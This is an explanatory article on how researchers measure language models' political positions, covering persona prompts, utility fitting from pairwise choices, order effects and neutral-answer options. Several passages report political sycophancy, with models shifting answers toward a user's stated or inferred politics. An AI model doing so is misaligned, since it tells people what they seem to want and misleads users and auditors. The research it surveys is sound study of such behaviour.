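# Political positions of language models, and whether they match the groups a model is asked to speak for

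## What it means for a language model to have a political position, or to speak for a group

A language model's political position is a summary that researchers compute from its answers to political questions. They may ask the model to choose between two policies, to agree or disagree with a statement, or to fill in an opinion poll. They can also tell it to answer as a particular person or group, such as a senator, a party, or a retired nurse in Ohio, and compute a position for that person or group from the same questions. People cite the answers a model gives without such an instruction in public arguments about bias in AI products. Social scientists are interested in the answers it gives in character, and some hope to test surveys on simulated respondents before paying for real ones.

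### Where a position comes from

A language model is a conditional probability distribution. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, it assigns a probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) to every token that could come next. A program draws one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but replacing "come" with "eat" reverses this. Personas work the same way, since a different opening text produces a different distribution over answers.

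A base model is a model trained only on internet text, and it only continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions and human judgements. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the type behind products such as ChatGPT. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) describes the usual way of using the judgements. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and annotators rank them. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Developers use these scores to train the language model towards answers that people rated highly.

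This process gives the model a tendency to produce some answers more often than others, without anyone having to write a political position into it. Researchers infer the position from a sample of the model's answers, so the result depends on which questions they ask. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generally liberal across American poll questions but closer to conservatives on religion, so a questionnaire heavy on religion would have placed it closer to conservatives. The rest of the prompt also affects the answers. In *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined to give its stance on gun control 83% of the time, but the refusals disappeared when the prompt also contained arguments, even a balanced set.

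Researchers disagree about what it means for a language model to have a political position. Santurkar and colleagues deny that language models have opinions of their own and treat their answers as reflections of the people who shaped them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that the choices of large models are coherent enough to count as a value system "in a meaningful sense". The dispute has a limited effect on measurement, because both teams work from answers to questions and have to show that those answers are not merely a result of how they asked.

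### Default, movement and match

The *default position* is the political position that a researcher computes from a model's answers when the prompt assigns no persona. A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a named person, a party or a member of a described group. With these two ideas in hand, one can ask three separate questions:

1. Where does the model's default position lie?
2. Does a persona prompt move it?
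3. Does the moved position match the real person or group?

A model told to play a conservative may shift sharply to the right and still give answers that no conservative would give. A chart of the shift would look convincing even then, so it is easy to mistake the shift for evidence that the model reproduces conservatives' views accurately.

Mazeika and colleagues tested models on 150 American policy proposals, including "Abolish the death penalty at the federal level and incentivize states to follow suit." They presented outcomes in pairs, required the model to answer "A" or "B", and used the choices to fit a score to each proposal. Models seem to have defaults on the death penalty. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a proposal to *broaden* the death penalty is among the three lowest-scoring policies for more than one model.

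Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with no persona prefers federal abolition to the existing law in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 4 of 100 when told to answer as a Republican voter. The prompt has moved the answer by 86 points in the expected direction. Suppose also that 30 in 100 real Republican voters pick abolition when a survey offers them the same choice. The model's answer then fails to match the group, because it is 26 points too low and almost entirely leaves out a sizeable minority of the party.

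Suppose that 70% of real Democratic voters pick abolition, and that the Democratic persona raises the same invented model's rate from 90% to 98%. The persona has moved the model left, as expected, but has widened its gap with those voters from 20 points to 28. A persona prompt that has no effect can also match a third group perfectly, if that group happens to pick abolition 90% of the time.

Testing for a match requires real people's answers to the same question, which can be hard to find. *SocioVerse* (2025), a project that simulates populations with language models, includes a survey item asking whether respondents favor or oppose the death penalty for persons convicted of murder. This is close to the federal proposal but not the same, since someone could oppose federal executions and still object to the federal government pressuring states. Mazeika and colleagues compare their models with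 politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, not with politicians' own answers. That model's training data end on December 1, 2023, and they warn that the results may not reflect the politicians' current views. Their comparison therefore gives evidence about movement but doesn't settle whether the models match real politicians.

Data also show that a model's political position can shift without the model following its persona more closely. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the wording around the questions moved models' political coordinates in a fairly consistent direction, but it raised agreement with the answers expected of each persona in some comparisons and lowered it in others. The 95% interval for the effect on agreement was entirely above zero in 18 of 48 comparisons, entirely below zero in 15, and included zero in the other 15. This happens because playing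 a persona well means agreeing with some statements and disagreeing with others, so a general shift brings one persona closer to its expected answers and moves another further away.

### Speaking as someone, and speaking to someone

Persona prompts ask a model to take on different kinds of personas, and each kind needs different evidence to test it. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) sorts the personas in earlier research into demographic groups, well-known characters, and individuals profiled from their own data. A slightly different division helps for political work.

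When a model speaks for a named politician, such as a senator, researchers can compare its answers with the senator's votes and public statements, at least on policies that came to a vote. The comparison is less clear for a party, because "Answer as the Republican Party" could mean the platform, the members of Congress or the voters, who do not agree with one another on everything. If the prompt doesn't specify which, it is unclear what to compare the model's answers with.

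*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a first-person profile in Czech. The profile describes, among other traits, a man of 43 who works full time, lives in a municipality of under 1,000 people and isn't much interested in politics. It ends with the words "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". Two real men who fit that profile may vote for different parties, so the researchers don't claim to get individuals right and check only the totals.

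In the remaining case, the model answers as itself, without a persona, but has information about the user's politics. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, assigns the model a role with "You are" followed by an identity, and describes the user with "I am" followed by the same identity. If the answers shift when the user is described, researchers call this *sycophancy*, a tendency to give people the views they already seem to hold.

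In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied both what a model was told about the user and the persona it was assigned. They built 450 policy dilemmas, each with a neutral news event, and asked models to comment. The prompts disclosed the user's political type, the user's opinion, both, or neither. For five of their 13 models, they repeated the experiment with a persona assigned to the model. A panel of three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The assigned personas mainly changed the models' starting positions and had limited effect on how far a user's identity or opinion then shifted their answers. So a model playing a conservative still shifts towards a progressive user's views, and an experiment that mixes the two kinds of cue cannot separate their effects.

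A prompt that mentions no user still implies one, which complicates the idea of a default position. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models the 500 most partisan items from a large pool of Pew Research Center survey questions. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of items. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked who was likely to be behind a question with no introduction, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses, and about 75% of the time they said this person wanted the Democratic-leaning answer.

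Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the leftward lean at default is real, but they do not treat a model's account of its audience as proof of what drives its answers. Some of the asymmetry may also arise because there is less room to move left from 75% than right. Still, their results make it hard to treat the default as a property of the model alone. It is the position the model takes towards an unidentified person asking survey questions, who may resemble a political scientist more than an ordinary user. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for the same caution about personas, because simple persona instructions changed how strongly models endorsed political messages. The endorsements are therefore not stable attitudes independent of the prompt.

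### Two early studies

The best-known version of the idea that a language model could stand in for a group comes from Argyle and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They proposed that such a model contains many slants, each belonging to some part of the population, and that a suitable opening text can call up the right one. Critics usually described the model's bias as one overall slant. Argyle and colleagues used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in real human groups. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that conclusions from simulated respondents carry over to people when fidelity is high but not when it is low.

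Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for generated text. It should be indistinguishable from human text, let readers infer the persona's background, follow naturally from the prompt, and reproduce the patterns that link ideas, demographics and behavior in human data. They asked for repeated support for these criteria across different data and groups, but set no numerical thresholds.

In their most concrete test, they wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about whom that person had voted for.

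| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote as the matching respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

The correlations between simulated and reported votes were high (0.90, 0.92 and 0.94), but the backstories included party identification and ideology, which predict most Americans' votes. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans, but for independents who lean to neither party it was 53% in 2020, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues also said that fidelity does not mean simulating a specific individual.

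Santurkar and colleagues used a more demanding test, which was whether a model matches the spread of opinion in a group across many issues. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 American demographic groups. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it. Their measure takes the order of the options into account. With N ordered answers, closeness on a question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W (the Wasserstein distance) is the least total movement, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model puts all its probability on the next option down, W is 1 and closeness is about 0.67. If the model puts everything on "not at all", W is 3 and closeness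 is 0. A model's score for a group is its average closeness over the questions.

By default, every model was further from the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Human-feedback training did not improve the match. text-davinci-003 often put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people in real groups give differing answers. Its similarity scores were 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative, compared with about 0.80 and 0.81 for the small base model ada.

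Santurkar and colleagues used persona prompts to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three forms of prompt and counted whichever worked best on each question, which favors the models. Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups, but none of the disparities between groups disappeared. Closeness tended to rise for all groups together, so the groups that a model had represented badly were still represented worse than the others.

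The two studies are compatible because they tested different tasks. Argyle and colleagues gave a model about ten traits and asked it to choose between two candidates, while Santurkar and colleagues gave only one trait and asked for a whole distribution of opinion. A model can correctly predict how strong Republicans vote and still misjudge how many Republicans support a particular gun law.

Newer systems have replaced the models in both studies, so their scores should not be applied to 2026 models. The problems, however, have persisted. Yang applied an extended version of the closeness measure to seven open-source reward models and found no evidence that prompting could steer them away from their social biases. These models were closest to less-educated Southerners, unlike OpenAI's tuned models in 2023, which had a liberal, well-educated profile. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) lists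 other problems found in later research: models portray groups as more uniform than they are, are hard to steer toward profiles whose traits rarely occur together, and give different answers depending on how the persona is specified. In contrast, Neruda and colleagues report a low average error in reconstructing the totals of the 2021 Czech election.

### The order of the measurement

Answering all three questions takes a sequence of steps, and an early error makes the later steps unreliable. First, the language model makes many choices between policies, and a statistical model uses them to fit a utility for each policy. The researcher has to show that the choices are consistent enough for these utilities to predict them. The next step is to test the answer format. If swapping the labels A and B changes the result, or if most of the preferences disappear when the model is allowed to answer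 "neither", then the position comes more from the questionnaire than from the model.

A map that places a language model beside simulated politicians needs evidence that its main axis separates left from right and that the simulated politicians stand roughly where the real ones do. Once the model's default position is established, researchers can assign it personas and measure how far its answers move, and whether left-wing and right-wing personas move them equally well. The next step is to compare the simulated group with real people. The two groups must match in their averages, votes and internal disagreements, since a simulated party can have the right average but no dissenters.

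It is still unclear whether a position elicited by forced choice shows in what the model writes and does, a question Santurkar and colleagues left open in 2023. Training a model on the choices of simulated citizens relies on all of these steps at once, because the new model also learns whatever the simulation gets wrong about the citizens.

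## Turning choices between policies into utilities

To find a language model's political position, researchers can ask it thousands of questions that each offer a choice between two policies. They first reduce the answers to one number per policy, called the policy's utility. Several recent studies do this with the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the basic statistical model in 1927 for comparisons that people make.

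### From a prompt to a frequency

Each prompt presents two policies as Option A and Option B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Mazeika and colleagues also repeat each prompt with the options swapped and pool the answers from both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter both times.

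A single reply gives a researcher little information, because the program that runs the model draws it at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. A model that assigns 70% probability to "A" will therefore answer "A" every time at temperature 0, but in about seven runs out of ten at temperature 1. Mazeika and colleagues use temperature 1 and, in most experiments, run each prompt ten times. Each pair of policies is presented in two orders, which makes twenty replies per pair. The share of these replies that pick a policy is its observed frequency against the other one.

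### Fitting the numbers

In a Thurstonian model a policy's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the policy with the higher utility on that occasion wins. For a policy x,

U(x) ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x)).

Here U(x) is the utility of x on a given occasion, and N(μ(x), σ²(x)) is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The draws for two policies x and y are independent, so their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Policy x wins when the difference is positive, which happens with probability

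P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The symbol ≻ means "is chosen over". Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(z) approaches 1 as z increases. When researchers report a policy's utility as a single number, that number is μ(x).

Suppose a carbon tax has a mean utility of 1.0 and a school-voucher scheme 0.4, each with variance 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances sum to 1, so the language model should choose the tax with probability Φ(0.6), or about 0.73.

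Now suppose that the tax actually won 18 of the 20 replies, a frequency of 0.90. A gap of 0.6 is too small for that, since Φ reaches 0.90 only at 1.28. A fit by maximum likelihood looks for the values under which the observed replies are most probable, so it raises the mean of the tax and lowers that of the vouchers. How far it can go depends on the other pairs in which the two policies appear. Add a third policy, a higher minimum wage, and hold all variances at 0.5:

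| Pair | Observed frequency | Gap that would match it | Fitted gap | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax over vouchers | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Vouchers over wage | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Tax over wage | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.50 | 0.93 |

The first two gaps add up to 1.80, but the third pair implies a gap of 1.28, so no three means can match all three gaps. The fitted means are a compromise that misses every frequency by a few points.

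If the variances are also free, as in the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the fit can raise the variance of the minimum wage to about 2.4 and match all three frequencies exactly. This flexibility is useful when answers about a policy really are erratic. With few comparisons per policy, though, it can also hide inconsistencies that an evaluator would want to see.

If a language model picks the same policy all 20 times, fitting moves the two policies' mean utilities apart until other comparisons limit the gap, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1. Such a pair shows which policy has the higher utility but gives little information about the size of the gap. Most of that information comes from pairs on which the model's answers are split.

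### Choosing which pairs to ask

A list of 150 policies contains 11,175 pairs. Twenty replies for each would take 223,500 queries, and the researcher would have to repeat them for every further model and every persona. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the Thurstonian method to 144 scenarios and did collect all 10,296 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of the pairs and let the fit so far guide the selection:

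1. They compare each outcome with a fixed number of others, picked at random, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. For every pair they have not yet asked about, they compute the gap between the two fitted means and count how many comparisons the two outcomes have already had.
3. They keep the pairs that are low on both counts and take a random batch of these. If there are too few, they loosen the limits, and then fill the batch with random pairs.
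4. They put the new pairs to the language model, refit, and go back to the second step.

Most of the questions therefore involve pairs with similar estimated utilities or outcomes with little data. Mazeika and colleagues report that choosing pairs this way gives more accurate results than choosing them at random, for the same number of queries. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows their set-up, makes 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, about a tenth of the 124,750 possible pairs.

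Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step, in which they take the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs that were not asked about, add them to the data as "pseudolabels", and fit again. Any later test of the fit has to exclude the pseudolabels, because they agree with the fitted model by construction.

### What a utility means

The means enter the formula only as differences, so the probabilities stay the same if we add 5 to every mean. They also stay the same if we double every mean and every standard deviation. This means the choices determine the utilities only up to shift and scale, and a researcher has to set both by convention. *Pre-training interventions*, for example, fixes every variance at 1. With that convention, the gap of 0.6 between the tax and the vouchers would give a probability of 0.66 rather than 0.73.

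Utilities fitted separately for two personas can't be compared directly, because each fit has its own zero and its own unit. If the carbon tax has a utility of 1.2 under a Democratic persona and 0.8 under a Republican one, that doesn't show which persona likes the tax more. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fit a separate Thurstonian model for each persona, then standardize its utilities by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

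Standardizing removes information about how firmly a persona chooses. Suppose all variances are 1, and three policies have utilities 2, 0 and −2 under one persona but 1, 0 and −1 under another. The two lists are identical after standardizing, but the first persona picks its favorite over the middle policy 92% of the time and the second only 76% of the time. An evaluator who cares about this difference should report it separately.

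Utilities also have no neutral point. A standardized utility of 0 marks the average of the policies on the list, not indifference or the political center. If an evaluator added thirty proposals that the language model always rejects, the average would fall and every other policy would appear to gain support. A model that disliked all 150 proposals would still dislike some less than others, and those would have utilities above 0. One remedy is to add a reference item, such as "Federal law on this issue stays as it is", and read the other utilities relative to it.

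The size of a utility gap measures how reliably a model picks one policy over another, not how much is at stake. A large gap can therefore separate two trivial reforms if the model picks the slightly better one every time. When the policies concern different issues, such as a carbon tax and a minimum-wage rise, the choice depends both on whether the model favors each measure and on which issue it puts first, and the utility mixes the two.

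### The Bradley-Terry alternative

Many researchers use a simpler model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each policy i a single score θᵢ, and the probability that i wins against j is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Reward models use the same formula. Like the Thurstonian one, it depends only on the difference between two utilities, but it converts that difference to a probability with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The choice of curve matters little in practice, but it changes the units, so a probability of 0.73 now corresponds to a difference of 0.97.

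The lack of a separate variance for each policy matters more. If a policy has mean 1, its rival has mean 0, and both have variance 0.1, the Thurstonian model predicts that the first will win 99% of the time. If the rival's variance is 2 instead, perhaps because its wording is vague and the language model interprets it differently from run to run, the figure drops to about 75%. Bradley-Terry has no parameter for this inconsistency, so it can only account for the rival's occasional wins by moving its score closer to those of the policies it sometimes beats.

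A smaller statistical model is easier to extend, however. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. They added a constant to the Bradley-Terry formula for the effect of being listed first, so the fit separates a preference for a task from a preference for the letter that labels it. They also penalized large scores, so that pairs in which the same task always won don't drive scores to infinity. *Who can we trust?* (2026) distinguishes a "hard" version of Bradley-Terry, fit to wins and losses, from a "soft" version, fit to probabilities.

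Neither the Bradley-Terry nor the Thurstonian model can represent a cycle, in which a is preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that in Bradley-Terry, if a scores higher than b and b higher than c, then a must score higher than c. In the Thurstonian model, the policy with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. Both models will still produce a ranking when a language model's choices form a cycle, so the researcher has to check whether that ranking can be trusted.

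### How well one ranking fits

One check is accuracy on held-out pairs. The researcher sets some pairs aside before fitting, then counts how often the fitted utilities correctly predict which policy wins. Guessing gets half of them right. Another check is the share of randomly chosen triples of policies that form a preference cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

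Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes and found that coherence improves with scale on both measures. They compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Held-out accuracy rose steadily with scale, and cycles fell below 1% of triples in the largest models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models, using newer models and different material.

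The 500 outcomes vary widely, however. They include receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model doesn't need a refined value system to rank those two consistently. Policies differ less from one another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the fitting for seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out policy pairs with an accuracy of 0.889 to 0.958. The mean was 0.921, the lowest of the paper's four domains, compared with 0.986 for lives saved among followers of different religions. A single ranking therefore predicts roughly eleven in twelve policy choices, but a model could still be inconsistent on particular issues.

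This kind of accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it checks only which policy wins. A prediction of 0.95 counts as correct even when the observed frequency is 0.55. Even a perfect set of utilities would miss some close pairs, because a policy with a true probability of 0.55 will lose the majority of twenty replies about one time in four. Cycle rates have a similar weakness, since random triples mostly contain items that are far apart. *Pre-training interventions* uses a harder test, drawing triples of neighbors in the fitted ranking.

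Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue against describing a model's preferences with a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people to sacrifice in driving dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained statistically significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

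Their explanation is that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that a different one may be at work in each run. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, which predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. On the driving dilemmas Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. (On artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the second figure is less secure.)

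The formal test behind this objection is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it looks. It checks whether x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. Thurstonian models are guaranteed to satisfy this condition only when every item has the same variance, although Chawla and colleagues say that all of them satisfy it. For example, if three policies have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 4, the top policy beats the middle one 94% of the time but the bottom one only 69% of the time. This violates the condition even though there is only one ranking. A majority cycle such as the one with the athlete is stronger evidence, because unequal variances can't produce it.

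Chawla and colleagues did not test policy choices, and they used mid-sized models, whereas the cycle rates below 1% come from the largest models in the earlier study. Their idea still matters for political positions. If a language model answered as a progressive in 60% of runs and as a conservative in the other 40%, the pooled replies would yield mild utilities and a moderate position that no single run had expressed.

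### What coherence leaves open

The comparisons of cities are the simplest illustration of why a good fit is not evidence of values. If a language model is asked many times which of two cities has more people, its answers can be used to fit a utility for each city. For three of the seven models in the study, a single ranking of the cities accounted for all or nearly all of the answers. That ranking reflects what the models know about population rather than any preference for large cities. A ranking of policies could likewise reflect what a model has learned about which policies educated people praise.

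It is also unclear whose values a coherent ranking would represent. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to Gemma-3-27B under six personas and with no persona. The mathematician persona preferred technical problems and the slacker persona preferred quick tasks, as their prompts would suggest. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the model without a persona. Since the same weights can produce conflicting rankings, a researcher needs a reason beyond coherence to call the default ranking the model's own.

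Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that compute a number from a model's internal activations, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities, which suggests that the ranking exists inside the network and not just in its replies. But a probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma's default choices also predicted the evil persona's utilities to some extent (a correlation of 0.24), even though those utilities conflicted with the default ones. The internal signal therefore seems to track, at least partly, what the current persona prefers.

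Coherence is even weaker evidence of accuracy. A model answering as a senator could make choices that contain no cycles and still back bills that the senator voted against. A caricature may even score higher on coherence than an accurate persona. A persona that follows one crude rule, such as always picking the policy with lower taxes, will rarely contradict itself, whereas real voters often hold inconsistent views.

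### Decisions for the evaluator

An evaluator has to make four decisions before the first query, and each can change the resulting position. The first is which policies to list, because every utility is relative to that list. Gilg and colleagues tested the effect of a similar choice by removing one of their five sources of tasks at a time and refitting the utilities. The utilities of the remaining tasks correlated with the original ones at 0.931 to 0.990, so they were fairly stable but still depended on which other tasks were included. Utilities from a political list could be less stable if the list covers an issue with only one or two proposals.

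The second decision is how to word the proposals. A proposal that combines two measures gets a single utility, so nobody can tell which measure drove the model's choices. It also helps to write proposals at a similar level of detail, since otherwise the model may choose one because it is more detailed.

With a fixed number of queries, an evaluator must choose between covering more pairs and sampling each pair more often. For example, 22,350 queries are enough to ask about every pair among 150 policies once in each order, or about some 1,100 pairs twenty times each. Covering more pairs gives the fit more links between policies, while repeating queries shows whether the result for a particular pair is reliable, which is necessary for counting cycles. For a pair that the model splits evenly, the standard error of the frequency is 16 percentage points with ten replies and 11 with twenty. Mazeika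 and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted means were more sensitive to the number of samples than to temperature. The means correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings.

*Pre-training interventions* reads the probabilities of the two answer tokens directly instead of sampling repeatedly. This gives an exact number rather than a noisy frequency, but not every developer provides access to those probabilities. It also doesn't remove a model's bias toward a particular position or letter. *Who can we trust?* warns that raw probabilities from language models have a systematic position bias, so the evaluator still has to ask in both orders or correct for order in the fit.

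## What forced choices and wording do to the answer

Language models sometimes choose an option because of its label rather than its content. Mazeika and colleagues sampled pairs of outcomes between which two leading models had no firm preference. GPT-4o mostly answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered "B", regardless of which outcome had that label. When swapping the labels alone changes the choice, researchers call it an *order effect*. Larger models show it less often, but even the most capable ones in the study occasionally did. The effect appears when a choice is close. Close choices are more common between political proposals than between options involving things like kayaks and asteroids, so anyone measuring political positions has to account for order effects.

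### Two ways to score 0.5

In the earlier example of the carbon tax and the school vouchers, the model gives ten replies in each order. A model that always says "A" picks the tax ten times when it comes first and never when it comes second, so the tax wins 10 of 20 replies, a frequency of 0.5. A model that answers at random picks the tax about five times in each order, which is also about 10 of 20. The Thurstonian fit receives about the same frequency in both cases and treats the pair as a tie.

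Mazeika and colleagues think this should be read as a tie. They argue that a model with no preference still has to answer, so it settles on one letter as a placeholder. They offer two pieces of evidence.

Across a wide range of models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when each pair of policies was asked in both orders and the answers were averaged. If an evaluator asks each pair in only one order, a model that answers "A" as a placeholder, without preferring that policy, gives a unanimous win to whichever policy came first. No ranking of the policies can predict these wins. Averaging over both orders replaces the false win with a tie.

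In a small experiment, GPT-4o was asked to choose between a car and a sum of money, labeled "A" and "B", and then asked again with the options swapped. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. The content of the options evidently affected its answers, and it chose "A" regardless of content only when the two were close in value.

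The better fit shows that the answers on such pairs contained little information about a ranking, but it doesn't show why. A model that never compared the options would also produce false wins when each pair is shown in only one order, and averaging over both orders would remove those wins just as well.

The car example rules out inattention, at least for cars, but not a constant push toward one letter. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" are the sum of its preference for the outcome listed as A and a fixed bonus for the letter. If its preference for the carbon tax is 0.5, which alone would make it pick the tax 62% of the time, and the bonus is 6, the model answers "A" more than 99% of the time in either order. Twenty replies will usually be twenty "A"s, and the evaluator will record indifference even though the model prefers the tax.

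A weaker bonus causes a less visible error. Suppose the model's preference for the tax is worth 1, so that it would pick the tax 73% of the time without a bonus. With a bonus of 3 for the first option, it picks the tax 98% of the time when the tax comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which makes a clear preference look almost even. Adding Wang and colleagues' constant to the Bradley-Terry formula would recover the full preference here, provided the bonus is the same for every pair.

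Repeating the money test with smaller steps could separate the two accounts. If GPT-4o is indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should choose the money in both orders when the amount rises to $3,100. If it still answered "A" at $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, its tendency to pick that letter would be hiding weak or undecided preferences across a wide range of amounts. Decision theorists use the term *preferential gap* for a pair of options that an agent has not ranked at all. A gap differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. The amounts in the published example, $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, are too far apart to show which account is right.

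An evaluator can roughly test a model's preference by raising a proposed minimum wage from $12 to $15 to $20 and finding where its choice flips. Most policies, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, have no amount to vary. For these, a model that always answers "A" picks each option with a frequency of 0.5 across both orderings, and that result could mean indifference, indecision, a hidden preference or a failure to weigh the options.

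### Offering a way out

The obvious remedy is to let the model say that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this for one of the most widely discussed findings in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked the same model which lives it would favor among the same eleven countries, using a five-point scale with a midpoint labelled "No preference" and a four-point scale with no midpoint. They asked about every pair of countries in both directions, three times each.

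When GPT-4o could choose the midpoint, it did so in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored exactly 0.50. Without the midpoint, some countries again scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues therefore failed to replicate the unequal valuation of lives by nationality in one model. They did not retest the political results, the comparison with simulated politicians or the general claim that utilities are coherent.

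Their result is still hard to reconcile with the indifference account. If GPT-4o has no preference between countries and expresses that in a forced choice by repeating a placeholder, testing in both orders should have returned every country to 0.50. Instead, the scores stayed uneven in a way that resembled the original finding, though with only three repeats some of this could be noise. Either the forced format produces consistent preferences that the model otherwise lacks, or the model has a lean and the midpoint lets it hide this by giving the respectable answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that swapping the order is no substitute for a neutral option.

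How far this carries over to policies is uncertain. Developers have strong reason to train a model on the norm that all lives are equal, and the neutral midpoint expresses that norm. There is no similar norm that a carbon tax and a school-voucher scheme are equally good, so a model might choose a neutral option much less often when comparing policies.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, in which 24 language models compared pairs drawn from sixteen abstract values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity. In the forced version, a model had to say which of two values takes priority. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two are equal or that it depends. Each model was given every pair in both orders and five phrasings, which makes 1,200 questions. In the expanded version, even the most decisive model gave a neutral answer 48.2%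 of the time, and the least decisive did so 100% of the time.

They then checked whether a model's ranking of the values matched its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. In one, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial must choose between two actions that serve different values. They measured the match with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

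| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

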